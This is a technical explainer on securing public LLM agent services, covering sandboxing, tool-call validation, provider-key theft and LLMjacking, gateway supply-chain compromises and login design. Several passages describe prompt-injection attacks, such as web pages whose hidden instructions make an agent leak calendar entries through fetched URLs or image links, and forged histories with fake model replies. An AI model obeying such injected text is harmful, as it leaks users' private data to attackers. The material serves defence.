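# Sandboxing, authentication and request accounting for public LLM agents

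## The parts of a public agent service and who can misuse it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a program that calls an LLM in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back to it. This lets the agent run code, fetch web pages or change a calendar. A public agent is one that strangers can use over the internet, often by providing only an email address. Its operator pays for the model and the machines, and is responsible for what happens on them.

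Operators control such a service with techniques that mostly predate language models. Sandboxing runs the agent's code in an environment that limits what the code can read, change, consume and contact. Authentication establishes which user made a request, and therefore whose files and accounts the agent may access. Request accounting measures what each user consumes and cuts them off at a limit. These techniques are harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary website, because text from outside the company, including text that no user wrote, helps determine what the agent does next.

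Suppose an ordinary data-analysis assistant is open to anyone with a free account. A user uploads a spreadsheet, asks questions about it in plain language and gets back figures and charts. On a typical day, 2,000 people each start three sessions, for a total of 6,000. A session is one user's continuous piece of work, with its message history and files. The assistant has three tools: a Python runner, which executes programs that the model writes; a web fetcher, which downloads pages; and a calendar connection, for users who choose to link a calendar.

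### One request, from the browser and back

Suppose a user uploads a year of sales figures and asks whether sales dropped in weeks with public holidays, and whether Thursday is free for a meeting about it. The front end, which runs in the user's browser, sends the questions and the file to the backend, which is the operator's own set of servers. The backend holds the secrets, runs the agent loop and decides what to allow. The operator can't leave any important decision to the front end, because users can alter whatever runs in their own browsers.

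After checking who the user is, the backend assembles a list of messages: the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools, the session's history and the new question. It sends the list to the model provider, which runs the model and bills the operator. In many services, the call passes through a gateway, a server that holds the provider keys and counts usage.

The model returns only text. According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It outputs a structured request, called a tool call, and other software performs the operation. Here the tool call might name the web fetcher and give the address of a list of public holidays. The backend reads the request, checks it, downloads the page, adds the contents to the message list and calls the model again. The next reply contains a thirty-line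 Python program, which the backend passes to a sandbox along with the spreadsheet. The backend then adds the output to the message list. The next tool call is a calendar request, to which the backend attaches a delegated token, a credential that lets the agent use another service for one user within stated limits. When a reply contains no tool call, the backend sends the text to the browser and the loop ends.

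Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe much the same cycle in the agents they examined, except that the loop also ends after a maximum number of steps. This limit prevents a model that keeps requesting tools from running the loop indefinitely. They also warn that the message list can contain sensitive material the user should not see, such as raw tool results, so the backend has to choose which parts to show.

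Where a tool runs affects who controls it. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the operator's application, from server tools such as its web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. An operator who replaces the assistant's web fetcher with a server tool has less to build, but the operator's network rules no longer apply to the fetching.

### What the request costs

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word in English. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model, the company's most capable general release, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input grows faster than newcomers expect because the interface is stateless, as the JavaScript runtime maker Deno notes in its guide to tool use. The provider does not carry the conversation over between calls, so the backend sends all of it every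 time.

Suppose the opening message list is 4,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500 and tool results make up 1,500. Over *n* calls, the input totals 4,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1) tokens. The sales question takes six calls, so it uses 54,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, which cost about 55 cents. Caching lowers the cost because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text read from a cache. If everything sent in an earlier call qualifies, the same question costs about 24 cents, excluding any fee for storing the text. With one such question per session, the assistant's daily model bill is roughly $3,300 without caching and $1,440 with it. A cheaper model would lower both figures, but the input would still grow with the square of the number of calls.

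### What changes when strangers can use it

A company that gives an agent to its own staff knows who they are, can discipline them, and pays for usage that is at least nominally work. The operator of the public assistant has none of these advantages. Blocking an abusive account achieves little if the same person can open another in a minute, and free users have no reason to care what a question costs the operator.

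The attacker may not have an account. Honest users upload files they got from someone else and point the web fetcher at pages they have never read. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect attacks by who the attacker is. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user, who types instructions to the agent. In an indirect attack, the attacker is whoever owns or supplied the outside material, and the user is usually the victim.

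Misuse of the assistant takes four forms. The simplest is taking compute. Someone opens a free account and uses the Python runner to mine cryptocurrency, or to flood another company's website with traffic that appears to come from the operator. The model may refuse an open request for a miner, but it is less likely to refuse a miner that looks like an arithmetic speed test.

A user may be able to read another user's data wherever their sessions share something. If the Python runner reuses a sandbox without deleting one user's salary spreadsheet from a temporary folder, the next user can find it by asking for a list of files. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent serving several people needs a separate session store and a separate tool workspace for each person. The same separation must hold between customer organisations. Users or organisations whose data and usage the operator must keep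 apart are called tenants.

An attacker can also act with someone else's authority. For example, a user with a linked calendar might ask the assistant to summarise a web page. Hidden instructions on the page could make the agent look up next week's meetings and send them to the attacker's server by including them in a URL it fetches. Each step uses a tool the user is allowed to use. Chhabra and colleagues describe a similar exploit of Microsoft Copilot from mid-2025, called EchoLeak, in which emails containing engineered prompts could make Copilot send out sensitive data with no action by the user.

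A user can run up the operator's bill just by keeping the agent's loop going. On the figures above, a session of sixty calls instead of six generates 3.78 million input tokens and costs about $31, which is 57 times the cost of the ordinary question. Caching reduces this to about $2.90, still twelve times the ordinary cost. Without caching, a hundred free accounts running one such session a day would nearly double the operator's model bill. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit pay-per-use pricing in this way. The service may stay up throughout the attack, so an operator who monitors only for outages won't notice it until the invoice arrives.

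### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The calendar theft depends on prompt injection, which is text in a message, page or tool result that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that sends a model a CV with an instruction to score it. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV ordering the model to approve it.

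The title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database engine separately, so the engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

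Developers have partial defences. They can mark outside text as data, run detectors over incoming content, or train models to give priority to the operator's instructions. These help, but Chhabra and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which attackers who adapted their text to the defence got past eight defences 50% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a public service needs them to do much better, because the attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, fifty independent attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time.

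Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

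The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate on whose behalf it was writing. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone has tricked in this way into using its authority for them. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. His remedy is the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user never had one.

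Part of that remedy also works for the assistant. If the backend gives the calendar tool a token for only one user's calendar, no tool call can open anyone else's, however it is worded. But the token does not show whether the user or a web page prompted a request to read Thursday's meetings. Text from both is in the same message list, and the model's output does not reliably show which one prompted the request. For this reason, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues for deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model writes.

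Pirch and colleagues reach the same position by comparing the agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to the untrusted user, and the software around it corresponds to the kernel, the core that enforces permissions however the user behaves. A backend that ignores any user number in a tool call and takes the identity from the authenticated session would be a control. A line in the operator's instructions such as "never reveal another customer's files" would not, because only the model applies it and later text can override it.

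Pirch and colleagues found that four widely used open-source agents kept trusted and untrusted text in one context and ran file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code processing the input. Those agents run on users' own machines, so the results do not measure how often hosted services fail, but the same design error is easy to make in a hosted service.

A permission check in code outside the model will pass a calendar invitation to an outside address whether the user wanted it or a web page induced it, because the structured request is the same in both cases. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, according to a rule that David C relays from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the assistant, the backend would withdraw the calendar connection once the session had read a web page. It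 would also have to stop the fetcher from sending out calendar entries that the session had already read. These restrictions would block the theft but also break the sales question at the start, which needed a web page and a calendar in one session. Operators will often want a compromise, such as asking the user to confirm. If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

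### Where the OWASP lists place these risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks that many developers use as checklists. The two that apply here are the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, issued in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), and the current Top 10 for LLM Applications, issued in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The table matches the four kinds of misuse of the assistant to the nearest entries in these lists. The agentic titles come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, and the LLM ranks come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

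| Misuse | Nearest agentic entry | Nearest LLM entry and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Taking compute | Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | Unbounded consumption (6) |
| Reading another user's data | None by title | Sensitive information disclosure (2) |
| Acting with someone else's authority | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), Tool Misuse (ASI02), Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Prompt injection (1), excessive agency (3) |
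| Running up the bill | None by title | Unbounded consumption (6) |

The agentic headings fit loosely in places. The Python runner is meant to run code, so a cryptocurrency miner in it is not really "unexpected" execution. The headings mostly cover agents that an attacker has subverted or that have gone wrong on their own. But runaway bills and leaks between customers come from serving many people on shared machines at the operator's expense, so an operator who used only those headings could miss both.

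The ranks in OWASP's LLM list combine practitioners' judgement with records of incidents, and the two differ sharply on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams already work hard to stop it, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had mostly found easier routes. The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs. It rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly, in the release announcing the list (OWASP, 2026). Limiting what the model's output can reach is also OWASP's main advice against prompt injection, so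 an operator can start there without knowing how common injection attacks are.

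## Separating the browser, the backend and the model provider

Users can alter the front end, so the backend has to enforce the data-analysis assistant's spending limits and access rules. It must also check data from the model as carefully as data from the browser. Data crosses a boundary when it moves from the browser to the backend, from the backend to the model provider, from the model's reply to a tool, and from the backend to the user's screen.

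### What the browser may send

The browser needs to send only a session identifier, the user's new message and references to any uploaded files. The backend loads the message history from its own database, prepends the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and chooses the model, the tools and the limits.

Prototypes, by contrast, often start as a script that calls the provider directly. The developer moves the script into a web page, realises that the page exposes the provider key, and adds a small server that attaches the key and forwards everything else. The key is no longer in the browser, but the user still controls the rest of the call. The table compares a request body that this relay would accept with the one the assistant's backend should accept for the question about holiday sales.

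| Field | Bad request body | Good request body |
|---|---|---|
| `session` | absent | `"s_7f3a91"` |
| `text` | absent (it is the last item in `messages`) | `"Did sales drop in holiday weeks?"` |
| `files` | `["/data/1182/sales.csv"]` | `["f_20c9"]` |
| `user` | `1182` | absent |
| `messages` | the whole conversation, with the model's replies and all tool results | absent |
| `system` | `"You are a data analyst..."` | absent |
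| `model` | the name of any model the provider sells | absent |
| `tools` | `["python", "web", "calendar"]` | absent |
| `max_tokens` | `64000` | absent |

Each extra field in the bad body lets the user make a decision that belongs to the operator. A user can change 1182 to 1183 and ask about someone else's spreadsheet, or pick the most expensive model. The backend should reject any request with an unexpected field, because a field it ignores now may take effect after a later code change.

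The `messages` field is the most dangerous one to let the browser control. It holds a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. The provider keeps no conversation between calls, so it generally can't check those labels. A user who supplies the list can insert a reply that the model never wrote, such as one agreeing to set aside the operator's rules, and the model will continue from it as if it were its own. The user can also forge a tool result, which matters if the system prompt tells the model to trust the operator's tools more than the user's claims. Relabelling real content can also get around the backend's restrictions. For example, if the backend withdraws the calendar connection once a session has read a web page, an altered front end can present the page as something the user typed, and the calendar stays connected.

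A padded history also costs money. At $8 per million input tokens, a 500,000-token history costs $4 per call for input alone, about seven times the total cost of the sales question.

Some developers save storage by keeping the conversation history in the browser, along with a signature, a code that only the backend can compute. The signature lets the backend detect forged or edited histories, but a user can still send back an older history with its valid signature and so remove every later message. To detect this, the backend has to store the number of the latest message, and if it stores that, it might as well store the messages too.

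The session identifier identifies the conversation to continue but doesn't prove who is making the request. On every request, the backend must confirm that the session and any referenced files belong to the logged-in user. Otherwise, anyone who obtains or guesses a file's identifier can open that file.

### What the backend sends to the provider

Each call to the provider includes the messages, the tool descriptions, the model's name and a limit on the length of the reply. The provider key is sent with the call but outside the message list. The model can repeat anything in that list in its reply, so the code that assembles the list should leave out anything the current user may not read, including other customers' data, passwords and the delegated token for the calendar. Developers should also write the system prompt assuming that users will eventually read it.

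The provider's address must come from the backend's configuration, because a user who can change it can steal the provider key. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found this flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Any user of a vulnerable gateway could direct its calls to a server they chose, and the gateway would send the provider key with them.

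### Checking a tool call

Before running a tool, the backend checks the model's request against the tool's schema, then the user's permissions, then the remaining limits.

The schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a tool accepts. For the web fetcher, it might allow one field, an HTTPS URL of at most 2,000 characters. The backend parses the request once, rejects it if it doesn't fit the schema, and passes on the parsed version. If it passed on the original text, the fetcher might parse the URL differently and open an address the backend hadn't approved. Some providers can force the model's output to fit a schema, which makes malformed calls rarer, but a well-formed call can still name another user's file.

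A schema check also gives little protection when a field allows too many values. If the schema requires only text, it accepts a command that deletes a disk as well as one that starts a calendar tool. In April 2026 the security company OX Security published an advisory about Anthropic's software for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools run by others. One component ran whatever command its settings contained. LiteLLM (2026) had built on that component and had to restrict it, although an attacker needed a valid gateway key to reach it.

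The permission check determines whether this user may take this action in this session now. The backend checks whether the file belongs to the session's user, whether the calendar is still connected and whether it has withdrawn access to the calendar because of an earlier web page. If the action needs the user's approval, the approval screen should show the parsed request, with the real recipient and time, because the model's description could be wrong or come from an attacker.

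The backend applies limits last, so that a forbidden call doesn't use up any of the user's allowance. For the Python runner, it would check how many runs the session has left and cap the time and memory of the current run.

When a check fails, the backend returns a short error to the model as the tool's result, and the model can try again. Each failure has to count towards the loop's step limit, or a model that repeats the same bad call will keep adding charges. The error should be the same whether a file doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, because a difference would let a user discover which files exist.

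Results also need a length limit. If the web fetcher returns a 200,000-token page and the backend puts all of it in the history, every later model call in that session costs an extra $1.60 without caching.

### Showing the model's output in a browser

The model's reply may contain text that an attacker wrote, or text that the model wrote because it followed hidden instructions on a web page. So the front end has to treat the reply as untrusted input.

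Models usually format replies in Markdown, which the front end converts into HTML. Markdown can contain raw HTML. If the converter leaves that HTML in place, a reply can include a script, which the browser will run with the user's login. The front end should allow a short list of harmless elements, such as headings and tables, and display everything else as plain text.

Images can leak data without any script. In the calendar theft described earlier, the web fetcher sent the meetings out. If the operator then restricts the fetcher, the attacker can use the hidden instructions to ask the model to include an image in its reply, with an address on the attacker's server that ends in the text of Thursday's meetings. The browser requests the image as soon as it displays the reply, without the user clicking anything, and the attacker reads the meetings from the server's log. Network rules on the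 operator's machines don't block the request because it leaves from the user's computer.

A content security policy closes this route. The operator's site sends this header with each page to list the places from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The assistant draws its own charts and can serve them itself, so its policy can block images from every other site. An image relay on the operator's own domain reopens the route if it will fetch any address in a request.

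Links leak less because the user has to click them, but a link labelled "view full report" can carry the same data. The front end can show the complete address and ask before opening it. A stricter rule makes an address clickable only if it appeared verbatim in the user's message or in a search result, which excludes addresses the model built by adding private text to the end. Automatic link previews have to be disabled because they fetch the address without a click.

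The application should also treat files from the Python runner as untrusted. It should serve web pages and SVG images from a separate domain where the user's login doesn't apply, because both can contain scripts.

### Streaming, cancelling and losing the connection

The sales question takes six model calls and several tool runs, which could easily take a minute, so services stream text to the browser as the model produces it. Streaming weakens any server filter that looks for dangerous images, because the filter may receive only part of an image's address at a time. The browser's content security policy applies whether or not the text is streamed.

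When the backend accepts a question, it should create one request identifier, send it to the browser as the first item in the stream, and attach it to every model call, tool call and sandbox process used to answer the question. If each model call had only its own identifier, the stop button might end the current call while the agent loop went on to start the next. A shared identifier also lets the operator add up what the question cost.

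Connections sometimes fail before the first item arrives, and the browser resends the question. To avoid doing the work twice, the backend can allow only one running request per session and answer the duplicate with that request's identifier.

To cancel a request, the browser sends the identifier back. The backend confirms that the request belongs to this user and records it as cancelled, then closes the connection to the provider and kills any running program. It also has to check that record immediately before starting each new step, in case the cancellation arrived between steps. The provider may still charge for the interrupted call, which the section on usage covers. Cancelling doesn't undo completed actions, such as sending a calendar invitation, so the backend should list them for the user.

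A dropped connection is harder to interpret, because the server can't distinguish a user who closed the tab from one who briefly lost signal. If the backend stops immediately, a user who lost signal loses work that the operator has already paid for. If it always continues, a script can start hundreds of expensive requests and disconnect from each. A reasonable compromise is to continue for a minute while storing the output as numbered items. A browser that reconnects sends the request identifier and the last number it received, and the backend sends the remaining items. If the browser doesn't reconnect within that minute, the backend cancels the request. The backend may not detect a dropped connection until it next tries to write to it, so it should send a small message every fifteen seconds or so, even while a Python program is running without producing output.

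### What a thief can do with the provider key

A provider key is a long random string that the model provider accepts as proof that a call comes from the operator's account. Anyone who steals the key can send calls directly to the provider. Those calls bypass the operator's login, quotas and tool checks and don't appear in the operator's logs, but the provider still bills the operator for them.

One of the three developers at a Mexican software firm reported on Reddit that a thief had used the firm's Gemini API key to run up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours in February 2026. The firm normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, and the developer feared bankruptcy. Google's support staff at first cited Google's shared-responsibility terms, under which customers must protect their own keys. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* relies on the developer's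 account for the theft and the amount, and it is unclear how the thief got the key.

Several Reddit users suspected a change in what Google's keys could do. Leon explains the change in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. The security company Truffle Security had reported it to Google in November 2025. For years Google told developers they could put their Maps keys in the source of a public web page, because a key only identified a project for billing. But if anyone later enabled the Gemini API in the same project, the old Maps key could start to work for Gemini too, with no warning to the developer. Truffle searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that worked for Gemini. One was on the page of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

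That figure counts exposed keys, and The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) notes that nobody knew whether attackers had exploited the weakness. Google first classed the behaviour as intended, but reclassified it as a bug after Truffle sent examples from Google's own sites. It then began blocking exposed keys from accessing Gemini. Leon also points out that such a key could give access to files and cached text stored with the provider. If the assistant's backend kept users' spreadsheets there, someone who stole its key could read them as well as run up charges.

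By late 2026 there was an organised trade in stolen access. Google's threat analysts and its incident-response business, Mandiant, described it on 2 November in *The Rise of LLMJacking*. LLMjacking means running language models on someone else's account. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) traces the word to the security company Sysdig in 2024. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). The calls supplied Jet Night, an underground service that sold unlimited access for about $60 a month.

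That is roughly $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a thief would spend the assistant's daily model bill, $3,300 without caching, in about a minute and a half. Mandiant's cases come from companies that called in investigators, so they probably overrepresent large losses and can't show how common theft is. Even so, they show that an operator who checks spending once a day would catch such a theft far too late.

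Thieves also try to widen their access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on one group that tried to create more keys and enable more services in victims' accounts, and on another thief who repeatedly created and deleted service accounts to avoid rate limits. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a stolen credential could not at first reach any models. The intruder raised the credential's permissions, completed the sign-up steps for model access and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

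### Keeping the keys and capping the loss

The backend should read its provider key from a secrets manager, a service that stores keys in encrypted form, releases them only to named programs and records each release. The key should not be in source code, files on developers' laptops or anywhere the Python runner can read, and it must stay out of logs. LiteLLM (2026) reported in March 2026 that some configurations of its gateway had been copying whole request headers, including the keys, into spending records and monitoring data. Many more employees can usually read these records and data than can open a secrets manager.

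Each environment needs its own key, ideally in its own account with the provider. If a developer leaks the test system's key, the thief can spend only the test budget, and the operator can revoke that key without taking the public service down. LMG Security's *Google Gemini Changed the Rules* likewise recommends separating AI experiments from long-lived projects that contain public keys, because mixing them gave map keys access to Gemini. Within an account, the backend's credential should be able to call only the chosen models, not create keys or raise its own limits.

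A backend that uses separate accounts should keep each session on the account where it started, because OpenAI encrypts certain items in a conversation and ties them to the organisation that created them. When LiteLLM spread traffic over several organisations' keys, follow-up calls containing those items failed.

Short-lived workload credentials are better than a permanent key where the provider supports them. The platform running the backend gives it a signed statement of which program it is. The backend presents this statement to an identity service, which checks the signature and returns a credential that expires in, say, an hour. The backend repeats the exchange before the credential expires. This leaves no permanent key to be left in a repository, and a credential copied from an old log no longer works because it has expired.

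At $125,000 an hour, a stolen credential that expires after an hour can still be expensive. An intruder who controls the backend can also request new credentials as the backend does, and the intruder in CrowdStrike's case used a long-term key to obtain temporary ones. Expiry helps mostly against keys that leak and are found later, and much less against an intruder who is already in the system.

A cap on the provider's side covers both cases, because only the provider sees the thief's calls. An operator should check whether a setting actually stops spending, whatever its name suggests. When Tom's Hardware looked at Google's controls after the Gemini bill, developers using AI Studio could limit requests per minute or day, while customers of the larger Vertex AI service could set budget alerts, which send a message but don't stop the spending.

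Rate limits matter as much as the daily total. The assistant typically uses 324 million input tokens and 18 million output tokens a day. If its busiest minute is five times the average, it needs about 1.1 million input tokens and 62,500 output tokens a minute. With the provider's limits set at those rates, a thief who used all the capacity for eight hours would spend about $5,500 instead of nearly $1 million. A daily cap of $5,000 would stop the thief a little sooner, but it would also stop honest users. If the provider's spending totals lag behind the calls, the loss will exceed the cap. Operators who find that outage unacceptable can set the cap higher, but they should decide beforehand how much they are prepared to lose.

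Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule or after a suspected leak. The operator creates a second key, moves the backend to it, confirms that traffic on the old key has stopped, revokes the old key and then tests that the provider refuses it. The final test is easy to skip. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an xAI employee published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. The security company GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April.

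If a thief has already used the key, the operator should revoke it at once and accept the outage, then look for any keys, accounts or services that the thief created with it. One group in Google's report tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, so a normal bill doesn't prove that nobody has used a leaked key.

### Whether to use a gateway

A company can give each of its internal services a key that works only at the company's gateway and has its own budget. The gateway checks that key, replaces it with the provider's key, forwards the call and records the tokens used. A company with six services and three providers can then keep three provider keys at the gateway instead of as many as eighteen copies across the services. Someone who steals a service's gateway key is still subject to the gateway's limits.

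The drawback is that the gateway becomes the most attractive target for theft. Attackers compromised LiteLLM's supply chain twice in 2026, putting malicious code into the software that customers install. The first compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system downloaded automatically. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a criminal group, TeamPCP, published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March and used it to steal the credentials LiteLLM used to publish its releases. On 24 March the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

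The versions were available for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), their code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and secrets in environment variables (settings that an operating system passes to a program). It sent what it found to a domain made to look like LiteLLM's own. The security company Hudson Rock later obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen material and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports damage to 434,000 software pipelines, but that figure appears to be the number of files in the archive.

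The March attack is weaker evidence against gateways than its size suggests. Much of the archive came from machines that build and test software, where LiteLLM was one of many installed packages. LiteLLM reported that the attack did not affect customers running its official gateway image, a packaged copy with every component fixed at a known version. Trend Micro also concluded that the campaign had not specifically targeted AI systems. The attack mainly shows the danger of installing whatever version of any package is newest on a machine that holds secrets.

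In the 21 October compromise, unlike the earlier one, the malicious release also reached the official images, under labels such as "latest" and "main-stable". Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the code tried to copy stored provider credentials from the gateway's database, though researchers cautioned that this did not prove it had succeeded anywhere. About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' machines, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models they could reach.

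The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes the project's own analysis of the cause. On 27 May somebody committed the master key of an internal system to a public repository. The team flagged it, but "key revocation did not occur for the master key." On 10 October an attacker used the key to extract a token with owner access to all of LiteLLM's code. After March the company had restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes, but at the start of the week of the October release it relaxed the rule so that two engineers could ship fixes daily.

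Each malicious release was available for less than three hours, so an operator who fixed an exact version and waited a day before adopting any new one would have avoided both. But waiting also delays fixes for ordinary flaws, which need prompt repair. One flaw in LiteLLM allowed SQL injection in the code that verified keys, and Google's investigators saw an attacker use another to turn ordinary gateway keys into administrator credentials. A sensible rule is to delay routine releases but install security fixes quickly after checking their signatures. That check would not have caught the October release, which came through LiteLLM's own signing process.

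Gateways can also fail without an attacker. In July 2026 a change in LiteLLM rearranged messages sent to Claude models hosted by Amazon, which stopped much of the caching for one coding tool. Replies remained correct, but daily spending doubled or tripled for customers who reported the fault, until the company fixed it six days later. In April a brief database failure could freeze the gateway for up to two minutes, long enough for the surrounding system to treat it as dead and restart it, and every service that depended on the gateway went down too.

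The assistant as described has one backend and one provider, so the backend can hold the key and count the tokens itself. A separate gateway would add another machine to defend without reducing the number of copies of the key. Once the operator has several services or providers, there are more copies of the keys to protect, and a gateway is probably worth having. It should sit on a private network, with its administration pages closed to the internet, and be able to contact only its own database and the providers' addresses. That last restriction would have stopped the March malware from sending out anything it found on the gateway. The provider-side caps are still necessary, because a thief who steals the keys from the gateway's database can call the providers from anywhere.

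## Authenticating users and admitting anonymous ones

The backend uses authentication to establish who sent a request, and authorization to decide whether that person may do a particular thing, such as open a file. A service that identifies every user correctly can still show one user another's chats if it doesn't check authorization.

### How a login works

Most public services leave authentication to an identity provider, a company such as Google or Microsoft where the user already has an account. The usual protocol is OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, 2026) describes the sequence below. It became an official internet standards document, RFC 10017, in August 2026, as the RFC Editor announced.

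1. The front end asks the backend whether the user is already logged in. If not, it sends the browser to the backend's login address.
2. The backend generates a random secret and redirects the browser to the identity provider with a hash of it, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the secret.
3. The user proves their identity to the provider. The assistant never sees the password or other proof.
4. The provider redirects the browser to the backend with a one-time code in the address.
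5. The backend sends the code straight to the provider, with its own credentials and the original secret. The provider compares the secret with the hash and returns a signed statement of who the user is.
6. The backend checks the signature, the expiry time and that the provider issued the statement for this service. It then creates a login record and sends the browser a cookie with a long random string that points to the record.

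An attacker who intercepts the code in step 4 can't use it without the secret and the backend's credentials. The signed statement also contains a permanent identifier for the user. The backend should use this to identify the account, because an email address can pass to someone else.

The login record is separate from the assistant's sessions, and one login usually covers many of them.

The browser sends the cookie with every later request, so anyone who copies it can act as the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its digital identity guidelines in July 2025. They bind federal agencies, but many companies follow them too. A cookie that follows the advice in NIST's *Session Management* looks like this:

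`Set-Cookie: __Host-login=<random string>; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly; SameSite=Lax`

The `Secure` attribute restricts the cookie to encrypted connections, and `HttpOnly` hides it from scripts on the page. The `__Host-` prefix ties it to one host, so a neighbouring subdomain can't set or receive it. NIST asks that the cookie contain at least 64 random bits and no readable personal information.

`SameSite=Lax` stops the browser from attaching the cookie to most requests that other websites trigger. Without it, another website could make a visitor's browser submit expensive questions to the assistant under the visitor's login, an attack called cross-site request forgery. As a second defence, Parecki and colleagues recommend that the backend require a custom header on each request, because a script on another site can't add one without the backend's permission.

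### Cookies compared with tokens in browser code

Some front ends hold an access token instead, a string that other services accept as proof of permission. The browser can then call those services directly, so the operator doesn't have to relay the traffic. But any malicious script on the page can do whatever the front end can. The assistant is more exposed to such scripts than most websites because it displays text from a model, and one mistake in the Markdown filter could let a script through.

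Parecki and colleagues compare three designs on the assumption that such a script is already running.

| What the script can do | Backend keeps all tokens, browser holds a cookie | Backend gives the browser access tokens | Browser obtains and holds all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy tokens for use elsewhere | No | Access tokens only | Yes |
| Start a hidden new login and take fresh tokens | No | No | Yes, if the provider allows silent logins |
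| Send requests from the open page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Short-lived tokens help less than they seem to, because a script can copy the newest one every ten seconds. The front end exchanges refresh tokens for new access tokens. Under rotation, the identity provider replaces the refresh token after each use and treats reuse of an old one as a sign of theft. A script can defeat rotation by waiting until the user closes the page and then using the last refresh token, which the front end will never present again.

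With the cookie design, the script can still ask questions and read chats as the user while the page is open, but it can't copy the login and use it later from another machine. The assistant should use this design. NIST also advises against storing login secrets in the browser's local storage, where scripts can read them.

The drawback of server-side login records is that every backend server needs access to them. Parecki and colleagues recommend them only for small deployments and otherwise suggest putting the login data in a signed cookie. The assistant's backend already reads the message history from a shared database on every request, so one more lookup adds little work. The operator can also end a login immediately by deleting its record.

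### When a login should end

NIST requires an overall time limit on each login and another on inactivity. The backend has to enforce both, since a user can edit the expiry date on a cookie. If the login check breaks, the backend should refuse requests. The section on testing describes a login at the AI evaluator METR that failed open instead.

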